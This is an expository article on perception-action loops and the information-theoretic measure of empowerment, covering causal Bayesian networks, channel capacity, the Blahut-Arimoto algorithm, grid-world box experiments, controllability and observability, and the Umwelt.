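# Perception-Action Loops and the Role of Sensors and Memory in What an Agent Can Control

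## The perception-action loop and how control is measured in it

A perception-action loop is the cycle in which the actions of an agent, such as an animal or robot, change its surroundings, the surroundings change what the agent senses, and what it senses shapes its next action. Biologists and psychologists described the loop in words for much of the twentieth century. In 2004, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire in England began to describe it as a network of causes that could be used in calculations. A year later, they used the network to measure an agent's control as the amount of information it could send, through its actions, into its own later sensor readings. They called this measure empowerment and expressed it in bits.

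When a person adjusts a shower, her hand turns the tap, the water warms, her skin registers the warmth, and she turns the tap again or leaves it alone. If warm water takes ten seconds to travel up the pipe, the warmth she feels is a poor guide to what to do next. She does better if she remembers that she has already turned the tap. People who forget tend to turn it too far and scald themselves. Even this simple loop has a sensor (her skin), an actuator (her hand) and a memory.

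### Where the idea comes from

In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) trace the idea of the loop to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who wrote in 1909 about the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal senses it and acts in it. Uexküll later drew the loop as a "functional circle" that runs from a feature of an object through the animal's sense organs to its limbs and back to the object. His best-known example is the tick, whose every act changes what it can sense. It drops from its twig when it smells a mammal's skin, the landing brings it into contact with hair, and the touch of hair sets off its next movement.

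In a related proposal, the psychologist James J. Gibson described a place by what one can perceive and do there (recounted in Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, 2005). He argued that people and animals do not ordinarily see the world as geometrical space with Newtonian objects in it. On this view, a chair is something to sit on and lean against, whatever its shape, so an object is a chair only for creatures that can sit.

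William Powers, in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), located control at the agent's own senses, as empowerment does. A driver in a gusty crosswind moves the steering wheel constantly while the view of the lane hardly changes, so the driver is controlling the view. Powers' driver holds a perception near a target, whereas empowerment has no target and measures how many different sensor readings the agent could bring about.

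The mathematics came from communication engineering. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd treated control as a flow of information from a system into a controller and back, over one time step. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv later modelled the whole loop over any number of time steps in *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (2004). They used that model in *Representations of Space and Time in the Maximization of Information Flow* (2007) to study how simulated agents come to represent where and when they are.

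### Four variables and the arrows between them

The model splits the world into four parts. The sensor $S$ is whatever the agent reads at a given moment, and the actuator $A$ is whatever it does. An agent with several sensors or limbs still has one $S$ and one $A$, because each variable can stand for a combined state. The memory $M$ is the internal state the agent carries from one moment to the next. The rest of the system, $R$, includes the boiler, the pipes, the water, and the parts of the bather's own body that are not in the other three, such as the stiffness of her wrist.

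All four are random variables, so each of their possible values has a probability. Capital letters stand for the variables and small letters for particular values.

A circle of causes is awkward to calculate with, because every part of it is both cause and effect of every other. The remedy is to unroll the circle in time. Each variable gets a fresh copy at every time step $t$, and arrows run only from causes to their later (or immediate) effects, so that nothing ever loops back. The result is a causal Bayesian network: a graph without cycles, in which the probabilities of each variable depend only on the variables whose arrows point into it. Four conditional distributions, the same at every time step, describe the whole loop:

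- $p(s_t \mid r_t)$ is the sensor. The state of the bathroom causes a feeling on the skin.
- $p(a_t \mid s_t, m_t)$ is the choice of action. The feeling and the memory cause a turn of the tap.
- $p(r_{t+1} \mid r_t, a_t)$ is the response of the surroundings. The water already in the pipe and the turn of the tap cause the next state of the bathroom.
- $p(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, s_t, a_t)$ is the updating of memory.

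Multiplying them gives the probability of everything that happens in one turn of the loop:

$$p(s_t,a_t,r_{t+1},m_{t+1}\mid r_t,m_t)=p(s_t\mid r_t)\,p(a_t\mid s_t,m_t)\,p(r_{t+1}\mid r_t,a_t)\,p(m_{t+1}\mid m_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The past matters only through $R_t$ and $M_t$, so the modeller must include in them everything from the past that still has an effect. If $R$ leaves out the contents of the pipe, the same tap setting will have different results on different occasions, and nothing in the model will explain why.

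Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, a doctoral thesis from the same Hertfordshire group, divides the four distributions into two pairs. The sensor and the response of the surroundings describe the agent's embodiment, or how its body connects it to the world. The choice of action and the updating of memory describe its controller, which might be a neural network, a lookup table or anything else that can be described with probabilities. Capdepuy compares the model to the Carnot cycle, an idealised engine that gives an upper limit on efficiency however an engine is built.

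Researchers draw the memory arrows differently. Some models have no $M$, and the action depends only on the current reading. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, another 2004 paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv let the next memory depend on the current reading and the current memory, but not on the action. Capdepuy adds an arrow from the action to the next memory. This arrow changes nothing for a deterministic controller, because the current reading and memory already determine the action. If the action is chosen partly at random, though, an agent without the arrow has no record of the random choice unless its result later shows up in the sensor.

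### Mutual information and channel capacity

How much does the tap affect the skin? Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse telephone lines and telegraphs, has a measure for this kind of dependence. Start with uncertainty. The entropy of a variable $Y$ is $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces, on average, the uncertainty about $Y$:

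$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}.$$

Two things go into this formula. One is the channel $p(y\mid x)$, the rule by which inputs lead to outputs, and the other is $p(x)$, how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is what remains when the sender uses the inputs in the best possible proportions:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

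Suppose the tap has two settings, cold and hot, and the bather's skin can distinguish two temperatures. If the plumbing is perfect, the reading always matches the setting, so $H(Y\mid X)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. A bather who picks each setting half the time sends 1 bit per turn, which is the capacity. One who picks hot nine times in ten sends only about 0.47 bits, because the reading is easier to predict.

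Now let the mixer be faulty, so that one time in four it crosses the pipes and the water comes out at the wrong temperature. With fifty-fifty use the reading is still worth 1 bit of uncertainty in advance. But knowing the setting no longer settles the matter, and the uncertainty left over is

$$-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34\approx 0.81\text{ bits},$$

so the capacity is about $1-0.81=0.19$ bits. That is a steep fall for a tap that works three times out of four. Compare it with a tap that fails half the time. That one has no effect on the temperature at all, its capacity is zero, and its owner still gets the water she wanted on every second try. Being right three times in four is only halfway from useless to perfect in the count of successes, and less than a fifth of the way in bits.

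At the other extreme, a mixer that crosses the pipes every time again has a capacity of 1 bit. Control is complete even though the labels on the tap are wrong, because capacity depends only on whether different actions lead to distinguishable results.

Shannon originally interpreted capacity as a rate. Over many uses, and with clever coding, a sender can transmit information reliably at any rate up to $C$, so the faulty tap could carry about one reliable yes-or-no answer for every five or six turns. Researchers who apply the measure to a single action use the same number, but Shannon's guarantee doesn't cover a single use. The 0.19 bits is therefore best read as a score for how strongly the hand's action affects what the skin feels.

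### Setting the action instead of watching it

If we estimate $p(s_{t+1}\mid a_t)$ for a real agent by watching it and tabulating which $s_{t+1}$ follows each $a_t$, we can overestimate or underestimate its control.

Someone takes an umbrella at noon exactly when it is raining, on an island where it rains at noon on half of all days and the noon weather, wet or dry, always lasts past one o'clock. The umbrella predicts the one o'clock weather perfectly, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, even though the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Maximizing over input probabilities does not help, because the channel tabulated from these observations is also perfect, with a capacity of 1 bit. The problem is that the noon weather causes both the action, through the arrow from $S$ to $A$, and the later weather.

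The opposite mistake is to miss control that exists. If the faulty mixer clunks whenever it is about to cross the pipes, the bather can hear the clunk, turn the tap the other way, and get hot water every time. When the later reading includes only the temperature, it never varies, so its entropy is zero and so is its mutual information with anything, including her actions. An observer would conclude that the tap has no influence on the water, even though she is using it to keep the temperature constant.

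The solution is to intervene by cutting the arrows that lead into $A$, setting the action with a random source independent of the rest of the system, and observing the sensor. Judea Pearl's theory of causality, on which the Hertfordshire group relies, defines a causal effect by this cut, and writers mark an action set this way with a hat, $\hat a$. When a coin toss determines the umbrella action, its mutual information with the weather drops to zero. When a coin toss sets the tap, the mutual information between the tap and the sensor is 0.19 bits, or the full 1 bit for an agent that takes the clunk into account (the literature calls such knowledge context). Capdepuy repeats a comparison from Klyubin's thesis, in which doctors inject a radioactive tracer at one point in the bloodstream and look for where it turns up.

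The channel from action to reading then has two parts, the motor channel from the action to the next state of the surroundings and the sensor channel from there to the reading. Joined, they form the sensorimotor channel, which can carry no more than the narrower of the two:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid \hat a_t,r_t)=\sum_{r_{t+1}}p(s_{t+1}\mid r_{t+1})\,p(r_{t+1}\mid r_t,\hat a_t).$$

According to Salge and colleagues, a researcher can measure how an action affects a sensor reading by observing, without intervening physically, if they can rule out any common cause of the two and any influence of the reading on the action. In a simulation, the researcher can see the whole state of the system at every step and work out the causal effects from the records. With a real animal, it is hard to rule out those other influences or to observe the whole state.

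### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, give the definition for a horizon of $n$ time steps. It is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the sensor reading at the end of it:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}).$$

The maximum is taken over joint distributions of actions, so the agent can favour certain combinations of actions rather than only individual actions. The agent acts in open loop, meaning it fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not check its sensor while acting. Each sequence therefore counts as a single action, and the theory of simple channels applies unchanged.

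The horizon matters when actions take time to have an effect. If warm water needs three time steps to reach the shower head, a turn of the tap doesn't affect the next two readings, so empowerment over one or two steps is zero. Over three steps it is 1 bit. Over ten steps it is still 1 bit, even though the bather has 1,024 sequences to choose from, because the definition counts only the final reading, which has two values. In *Empowerment* (2005; the later survey shares its main title), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also allow the receiving end to be the whole series of readings, or to include the agent's later memory. If the whole series counts, a fourth step adds a second bit, because two turns of the tap then affect two separate readings.

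When nothing is random, each action sequence leads to one sensor reading. The agent does best by spreading its choices evenly over the readings it can reach, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those readings. The 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* describes a ten-by-ten maze in which an agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and can sense exactly where it is. Over one step, its empowerment ranges from 1 bit in a dead end (two reachable cells) to 2.32 bits in an open spot (five). Over five steps there are 3,125 possible sequences, but most end in the same cells as others, so the best-placed cell gives only 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) and the worst 3.46 bits (11). Klyubin and colleagues also compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average walking distance to all the others. Empowerment tended to be higher where the average distance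 was shorter, as in the central cells, although the agent had been given no preference for the centre.

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately end the channel at the agent's own sensor rather than at an outside observer's instruments, and they defend this choice with two examples. The first is whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions are the same if judged by the page showing afterwards, but different if judged by what the reader feels and sees while turning, so the answer depends on whose readings count. In the second example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make one particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of this, directly or indirectly, they will never know they have that control, so the definition does not count it. By the same rule, an agent with a hundred actions that all feel the same afterwards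 has an empowerment of zero.

This measure combines two questions: what an agent can do and what it can notice having done. A person whose actions have large effects far away will score low however much harm or good results, so the number does not measure impact. It is closer to a measure of what an agent could use to guide its actions.

### What the agent could do, and what it does

The definition doesn't refer to $p(a_t\mid s_t,m_t)$, which describes how the agent actually chooses its actions. The intervention cut the arrows from $s_t$ and $m_t$ to $a_t$, and the maximum replaced them with the best possible distribution over actions. A bather who never touches the tap therefore has the same empowerment as one who constantly adjusts it. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining that one removes the controller and studies the "empty shell" left behind, the agent's body.

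Information theorists can also measure the flow an agent actually produces. Nihat Ay and Polani still intervene, but they weight each action by how often the agent takes it in its real behaviour. For the bather who picks hot nine times in ten, with perfect plumbing, the actual flow is 0.47 bits and the potential flow is 1 bit. The potential flow through a channel is never smaller than the actual flow through it.

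An agent guided by empowerment therefore need not follow the action distribution that achieves the capacity. In the maze, such an agent walks to a cell from which it can reach many places, but it does not then move around at random. Salge and colleagues stress this because the formula contains an optimal action distribution, which readers tend to mistake for a recommended policy. That distribution is a recommended policy only for an agent that aims to get as much information as possible into its own sensor.

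Measuring an agent's potential control requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Rival measures such as predictive information, the mutual information between an agent's past and future sensor readings, can be computed from just a record of what the agent sensed. For most of their experiments, Klyubin and colleagues needed a model of the world that they could reset to the same state before trying each action sequence.

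### Computing the capacity

When outcomes are partly random and the channel has no convenient symmetry, the best action distribution usually has no formula. Researchers then use an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results are most distinctive.

Let the possible actions (or whole action sequences) be $a_1,\dots,a_K$, with current probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$.

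1. Give every action the same probability, $1/K$. Other starting points work too, provided none of the probabilities is zero, since the later steps only multiply and cannot revive an action that starts at nothing.
2. Work out how often each reading occurs overall under the current probabilities: $q(s)=\sum_i p_i\,p(s\mid a_i)$.
3. For each action, compute how far its own results differ from that overall mix: $d_i=\sum_s p(s\mid a_i)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a_i)}{q(s)}$.
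4. The average $\sum_i p_i d_i$ is the mutual information at the current probabilities, and serves as the estimate of the capacity.
5. Multiply each $p_i$ by $2^{d_i}$, divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one, and return to step 2. Stop when the estimate has all but ceased to change.

Salge and colleagues write the multiplier in step 5 as $\exp(d_i)$, which is equivalent if the logarithms in step 3 are base $e$.

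For the tap that errs one time in four, the algorithm leaves the equal starting probabilities unchanged because they are already the best. Now suppose the fault is lopsided, so that cold always gives cold water but hot gives hot water only half the time, because the boiler often fails to light.

| Round | Probability of cold | Probability of hot | $d$ for cold | $d$ for hot | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
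| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The cold setting's result is more dependable, so its share grows. As it grows, cold water becomes more common and $d$ for cold falls, until $d$ is equal for the two settings and the shares stop changing. The capacity is 0.322 bits.

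The arithmetic is easy, but the algorithm has to visit every possible action sequence in every round, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten.

### Gibson's objection

Gibson, whose account of places the Hertfordshire group adopted, had a low opinion of using Shannon's theory for perception. As Capdepuy reports the argument, a channel needs a sender and a receiver, but the environment does not send messages. Light reflects off a cliff edge whether or not an animal is there to see it. Gibson also complained that the word "information" was used in two senses. In the unpublished manuscript *"Information" in Visual Theory* (1969), he distinguishes the information in sensory input from the information in the optic array, the pattern of light that reaches a point of view from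 all directions, and says that people tend to confuse the two.

Capdepuy credits Klyubin's 2007 thesis with the reply that, although the environment is not a sender, the agent can be both sender and receiver. It sends signals to itself over time through the environment. The joint papers of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv use this arrangement, with the agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its own later sensor reading as the received one.

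The reply seems sound for empowerment, because the agent does select from a set of alternatives at the sending end. It works less well for perception in general. When the bather feels the water go cold because the boiler has failed, she learns something she never sent, and the picture of an agent talking to itself doesn't account for that. Gibson's complaint was about cases like this one, and the reply doesn't answer it.

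The measure also ignores what actions and readings mean. A bit that distinguishes a scalding temperature from a comfortable one counts the same as a bit that distinguishes two equally pleasant temperatures. Klyubin and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of the approach, because it lets the measure apply to any agent whose actions and readings one can list.

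## A box the agent can push but cannot see

In the first experiment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an infinite square grid with one box, which let them separate the agent's ability to change its world from its ability to sense the change. At each time step the agent moves left, right, forward or back, or does nothing, and its sensor always reports its exact position. The researchers varied whether the agent could push the box and whether the sensor also reported the box's position. For each of the four combinations, they computed five-step empowerment from every cell near the box.

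Without the box, the agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. These cells form a diamond around its starting point, with 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. Nothing is random, so empowerment over five steps is $\log_2 61\approx 5.93$ bits wherever the agent starts. An agent that tries to step into a fixed box stays where it is. A pushable box slides one cell in the direction of the step, and the agent moves into the cell the box has left.

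| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor does not report the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor reports the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An agent more than five steps from the box always has 5.93 bits of empowerment, because it cannot reach the box in time. A fixed box lowers the empowerment of an agent closer to it. An agent immediately to the left of the box cannot enter the box's cell and has to walk around it to reach the cells directly behind it. The detour adds two steps, which puts the fourth and fifth cells to the agent's right out of reach. The agent can therefore reach 58 of the 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 58 \approx 5.86$ bits.

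A pushable box raises the agent's empowerment when the agent can see it, because the agent can then tell apart outcomes that leave it in the same cell but the box in different cells. From the best starting points, it can bring about roughly 221 combinations of agent and box positions ($2^{7.79}$), between three and four times the number of cells it can reach.

A fixed box lowers empowerment by the same amount whether or not the sensor reports it. The box's position never changes, so reporting it would add no information about the agent's actions. The box still affects the reading of the agent's own position, because a step to the right that used to change that reading no longer does. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the agent could infer from this altered relation between actions and readings that something in the world had changed.

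The pushable box doesn't stop, slow or deflect the agent, so every action sequence leads to the same cell and produces the same sensor readings as it would on an empty grid, even when the agent pushes the box. Empowerment is therefore 5.93 bits at every position on the map.

This contrast depends on the researchers' choice of a weightless box and a grid without walls. If a push sometimes failed, or if the box could jam against a wall, the box would affect where the agent ended up and would show up indirectly, as a fixed box does. An unseen object goes completely undetected only if the probabilities of the sensor readings, given the actions, are the same with or without it.

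### Two steps beside the box

Five steps allow too many action sequences to follow by hand, but two steps allow only 25. Put the agent immediately to the left of the pushable box. Its 25 sequences end in 13 different cells. For ten of these, the agent's final cell settles where the box is. If the agent ends one cell to the right of its start, it has pushed the box once. If it ends two cells to the right, it has pushed it twice, and in the other eight it has never touched it. The remaining three cells each go with two possible positions of the box:

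| Agent's final cell | Sequence that pushes the box | Sequence that leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its starting cell | right, then left | nothing, then nothing |
| Diagonally forward and right | right, then forward | forward, then right |
| Diagonally back and right | right, then back | back, then right |

An agent that sees the box can therefore distinguish $10+3\times 2=16$ outcomes (4 bits), while one that doesn't can distinguish 13 (3.70 bits). If the box were fixed, the agent could not reach the box's cell or the one behind it, which would leave 11 cells (3.46 bits) whether or not it saw the box.

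The best way to choose actions also depends on the sensor. The agent that sees the box gets its 4 bits by making all 16 outcomes equally likely. If the agent that cannot see the box did the same, it would end in each of the three ambiguous cells with probability 1/8 and in each of the other ten with probability 1/16, which would give it only 3.625 bits. It gets more by making all 13 cells equally likely.

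### The limit set by the narrower channel

The agent's power to move itself and the box is the same whether or not it sees the box. Over two steps its motor channel has a capacity of 4 bits in both cases, and only the sensor channel differs. Capdepuy proved how the parts constrain the whole. If $C_M$ is the capacity of the motor channel, $C_S$ that of the sensor channel and $C_{SM}$ that of the two joined, then

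$$C_{SM}\le\min(C_M,\,C_S).$$

The proof rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem according to which nothing done to a signal can add information about its source. Take three variables in a chain, $X\to Y\to Z$, where $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. The information $X$ carries about the other two together splits up in two ways:

$$I(X;Y,Z)=I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

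The term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero because $X$ gives no further information about $Z$ once $Y$ is known, and the term $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative. Therefore $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$. The same argument from the other end of the chain gives $I(X;Z)\le I(Y;Z)$.

The agent's action, the next state of its surroundings and the reading it takes of them form a chain of this sort, $A\to R\to S$. Let $p^*$ be the action distribution that achieves the capacity of the joined channel. Then

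$$C_{SM}=I_{p^*}(A;S)\le I_{p^*}(A;R)\le C_M,$$
$$C_{SM}=I_{p^*}(A;S)\le I_{p^*}(R;S)\le C_S.$$

The last step in each line holds because a capacity is a maximum over input distributions. The distribution $p^*$ may not be the best one for the motor channel alone, and the states it produces may not be the ones the sensor distinguishes best.

The agent can fall short of both limits. On the endless grid, the position sensor has unlimited capacity because it could report infinitely many positions, and the motor channel carries 4 bits, but the agent that cannot see the box gets only 3.70 bits.

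Capdepuy gives a starker example, in which an agent can see but can act only by making sounds. Suppose a lamp in its room switches on and off at random, and the agent can either beep or stay silent. Its action determines whether there is a sound, so the motor channel carries 1 bit. Its eyes detect whether the lamp is lit, so the sensor channel also carries 1 bit. But the lamp is as likely to be lit after a beep as after silence, so the joined channel has zero capacity. That capacity would rise to 1 bit if the agent could hear its beeps or control the lamp with a switch.

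Control gets through undiminished when the sensor gives a different reading for every state the agent needs to use. In a world without chance, the agent loses some of its control whenever two states it can reach produce the same reading and no other reachable state makes up for it. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, sets a limit on the loss. Csaky compares an agent's control over some features $V$ of the world with its control over $\widetilde V$, the part of them it observes, and proves for a given starting situation that

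$$C_V-C_{\widetilde V}\le\sup_p H_p(V\mid\widetilde V).$$

The right-hand side is the most uncertainty about the features that any mix of actions $p$ could leave after the observation. In the two-step example, $V$ is the pair of positions and $\widetilde V$ is the agent's position alone. The most uncertainty that can remain is 1 bit, which happens when the agent goes only to the three ambiguous cells and the two box positions are equally likely in each. The gap can therefore be at most 1 bit, and it is actually 0.30 bits. The limit is loose here because an agent making the best use of its actions would also go to other cells.

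A second theorem of Csaky's bounds how much an agent can lose by pursuing one measure as a stand-in for the other. The bound depends on how much the gap between the measures varies across the agent's options, not on the size of the gap. Suppose an agent that cannot see the box chooses where to stand by its five-step empowerment. Every cell scores 5.93 bits, so the agent may well settle far from the box, where the two measures agree. At the best cell near the box the measures differ by 1.86 bits, so by staying away the agent gives up 1.86 bits of control over the state of the grid, the largest loss possible under the theorem. If the gap were 1.86 bits in every cell, both measures would rank the cells alike and the agent would lose nothing.

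### Controllability and observability

Engineers called the two halves of this problem controllability and observability long before anyone wrote about empowerment. A system is controllable if its inputs can steer it to any state, and observable if its state can be worked out from its outputs. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, connect controllability with the actuation channel and observability with the sensor channel. They explain that the two properties together determine whether a given control task is feasible.

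For linear systems both properties come down to counting dimensions. Let the state be a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, with inputs $u$ and outputs $y$:

$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t,\qquad y_t=Hx_t.$$

The system is controllable if the columns of $G, FG,\dots,F^{d-1}G$ span all $d$ dimensions, and observable if the rows of $H, HF,\dots,HF^{d-1}$ do. For the agent that sees and beeps, let the two numbers in $x$ be the brightness of the lamp and the loudness of the sound, neither of which affects the other. The agent affects only the loudness and sees only the brightness, so the columns and the rows each span one dimension out of two. The product $HF^kG$, which describes how an input affects the output $k+1$ steps later, is zero for every $k$, so no input ever affects an output, which neither test shows on its own.

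Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a combined measure of controllability and observability, and point out two differences from the engineers' versions. Empowerment can take any value from zero upwards, while the engineers' versions count dimensions and so are always whole numbers. Empowerment also doesn't require linear geometry, so it applies to any set of states with probabilities, including cells on a grid with a box.

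The first difference matters as soon as there is noise. A lever that barely moves a needle and a lever that swings it across the dial both control one dimension. If the needle also trembles at random, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the input's average power is limited, the capacity is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\text{signal power}/\text{noise power})$ bits. A signal with the same power as the noise gives 0.5 bits, and one with a hundred times the noise power gives 3.33 bits.

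*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) develops this calculation for linear systems using the controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how far inputs of a given energy can push the state in each direction. In this paper, empowerment measures how well an agent's control signals can be told apart later through imperfect sensors.

In engineering, observability also requires more of the sensor than empowerment does. The outputs must reveal the whole state, including parts the agent cannot influence, while for empowerment a reading need only reveal which actions the agent took. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats observability and controllability separately and expresses the shortfall in each as missing information. For example, if a state contains 120 megabytes of information and the controller's observability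 is 0.8, the controller needs another 24 megabytes to determine the state.

The word "control" has two senses here. A thermostat controls a room by making its temperature less variable, and Touchette and Lloyd study control as this kind of reduction in uncertainty. Empowerment measures how much an agent can make its readings vary with its actions. Capdepuy shows that the two quantities can be equal, using a channel that behaves like the bather's faulty tap, which has a capacity of 0.19 bits. If the bather always chooses hot, she lowers the uncertainty about the temperature she feels from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, which is also a difference of 0.19 bits.

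*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) also presents empowerment as joint controllability and observability, counting only influence that the agent's sensors register. But the channel in its formula ends at the next state of the world, which amounts to giving the agent a sensor that reports the whole state. One of the paper's examples resembles the visible, pushable box. A taxi moves on a five-by-five grid where a passenger waits at one of four marked places, and it can pick up the passenger and drop them off at their destination. One move in five goes in a random direction. The taxi's three-step empowerment ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It rises near a waiting passenger and, with the passenger aboard, near the destination, because the taxi has more ways to affect the world there.

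If the taxi could sense only its own position, picking up a passenger would not change its readings, just as pushing the unseen box does not change the agent's. A successful delivery would change them, even though the passenger is still unseen, because this simulation then returns the taxi to the centre of the grid.

### Control from inside and from outside

In the two-step example, an observer watching from above would credit the agent that cannot see the box with 4 bits of control, but the agent's own sensor readings support only 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues choose the lower figure on principle, just as they give the neurosurgeon's patient no credit for controlling a neuron whose firing the patient never perceives.

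An outside observer has to decide which results of an action to look at. The surgeon looks at neurons. A physicist might look at air currents, which would differ after almost any two movements of an arm. The estimate of an agent's control therefore depends on the observer's instruments and interests, and it can grow almost without limit as the instruments improve. Measuring control through the agent's own sensors gives a definite answer. The agent could in principle calculate that answer itself, which matters because Klyubin and colleagues want a quantity that could guide an animal or robot during its lifetime.

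Empowerment is measured from the agent's perspective, but it is still objective. Capdepuy stresses that anyone who knows the true probabilities of the loop, and what information the controller has, will compute the same value. An agent working from its own experience can only estimate those probabilities, so it can be wrong about its empowerment.

Suppose the neurosurgeon now connects an electrode to a light, so that the patient sees a flash whenever the neuron fires. The patient gains up to 1 bit of empowerment, although their brain can't do anything new. Someone who goes blind loses empowerment in the same way, even though their limbs still work.

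The main objection to measuring an agent's control by what its own sensors register is that it can change a great deal without registering it. The agent on the flat map can push its box until the box blocks someone's way, without any effect on the agent's own readings. An agent that seeks empowerment would also have no reason to keep away from the box, since all cells score the same. For anyone who has to live alongside an agent, the capacity of its motor channel looks like the more useful measure.

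But someone still has to decide which features of the surroundings to include in the calculation, and a displaced box and a disturbed current of air can both count for one bit. Csaky faces a similar decision about which hidden features of the world an agent ought to identify, and calls it a normative problem for the task's designer. The decision here seems normative too, because only people's interests make the box matter more than the air.

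### What exists for the agent

Neither measure identifies which differences in the world the agent can detect at all. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, answer that question with a definition intended to make Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt* exact. Take two possible states of the world, $w$ and $w'$, and let $P^{a}(w)$ be the probabilities of all the sequences of readings that could follow if the world starts in $w$ and the agent carries out the endless action sequence $a$. The two states are sensorily equivalent if

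$$P^{a}(w)=P^{a}(w')\quad\text{for every action sequence } a.$$

An agent cannot tell equivalent states apart whatever it does and however long it goes on. Grouping all equivalent states together leaves a coarser world, which contains only the differences the agent could discover. (When there are infinitely many states, Ay and Löhr work with a σ-algebra, a collection of yes-or-no distinctions that is closed under "not" and under countable uses of "and" and "or".)

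Under this definition, an unseen fixed box differs from an unseen pushable one. An agent that keeps walking right stops sooner if a fixed box is one cell to its right than if the box is ten cells away, so the two states are not equivalent. The agent can find the box by bumping into it, even though it senses only its own position. Ay and Löhr call this kind of distinction mediated because the agent has to act to make it. If the unseen box is pushable, every walk gives the same readings wherever the box is, so all the box's positions are equivalent and the agent's Umwelt contains no box.

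Ay and Löhr compare the agent's distinctions with a second set, which an outside observer can draw up by knowing how the world works. This set contains whatever the sensor distinguishes directly, plus every further distinction needed to keep track of how those differences arise. Their example has no actions and a sensor that reads 0 or 1. Without one redundant state, it looks like this:

| State | Reading | Next state |
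|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |

If the world starts in state 4, the readings are a series of fair coin tosses. If it starts in state 1, the first reading is also a fair coin toss. The second depends on whether the world has moved to state 2 or state 3, which are equally likely, and all later readings are fair tosses again. Both starting states therefore give every series of readings the same probability, so the agent can never tell state 1 from state 4. An observer who knows the table can tell them apart, because state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, whose readings differ, and state 4 does not.

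Ay and Löhr prove that the observer makes every distinction the agent makes, and the example shows that the observer may make more. They also prove, under some technical conditions (a compact world and continuous mechanisms), that the agent can imagine a different mechanism that uses only its own distinctions and predicts its readings perfectly. For the agent with the unseen pushable box, an empty grid is such a mechanism, though it is a false picture of the world that no experience on that grid could correct. The box is missing even from the observer's distinctions, because none of the agent's readings depend on it. Only an observer who cares about the grid for other reasons would record where the box is.

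Uexküll described the Umwelt as a perceived world joined to a world of effects. To decide how to join them, Ay and Löhr consider a passive observer, which can sense but not act, and a blind actor, which can act but has no sensors. Under their definition, the passive observer has an Umwelt, provided there is something to see, and the blind actor has none. They reject limiting the Umwelt to what the two worlds have in common, because the passive observer would then have none, although it can tell many things apart. They also reject including everything in either world, because the blind actor's Umwelt would then consist entirely of effects that only other people could see.

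Both agents have zero empowerment, one because it has no actions and the other because it has no readings. A camera bolted to a wall can therefore have a rich Umwelt but no empowerment. An agent can't have empowerment without an Umwelt, because its actions affect its readings only by changing the state of the world, and its sensor must be able to tell at least some of those states apart.

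## Evolving a sensor to fit a body, and a body to fit a sensor

In the box experiment, the researchers chose by hand what the agent could sense. In their other 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to select the sensors that gave the agent the most empowerment. They then fixed the sensor and evolved the set of moves available to the agent.

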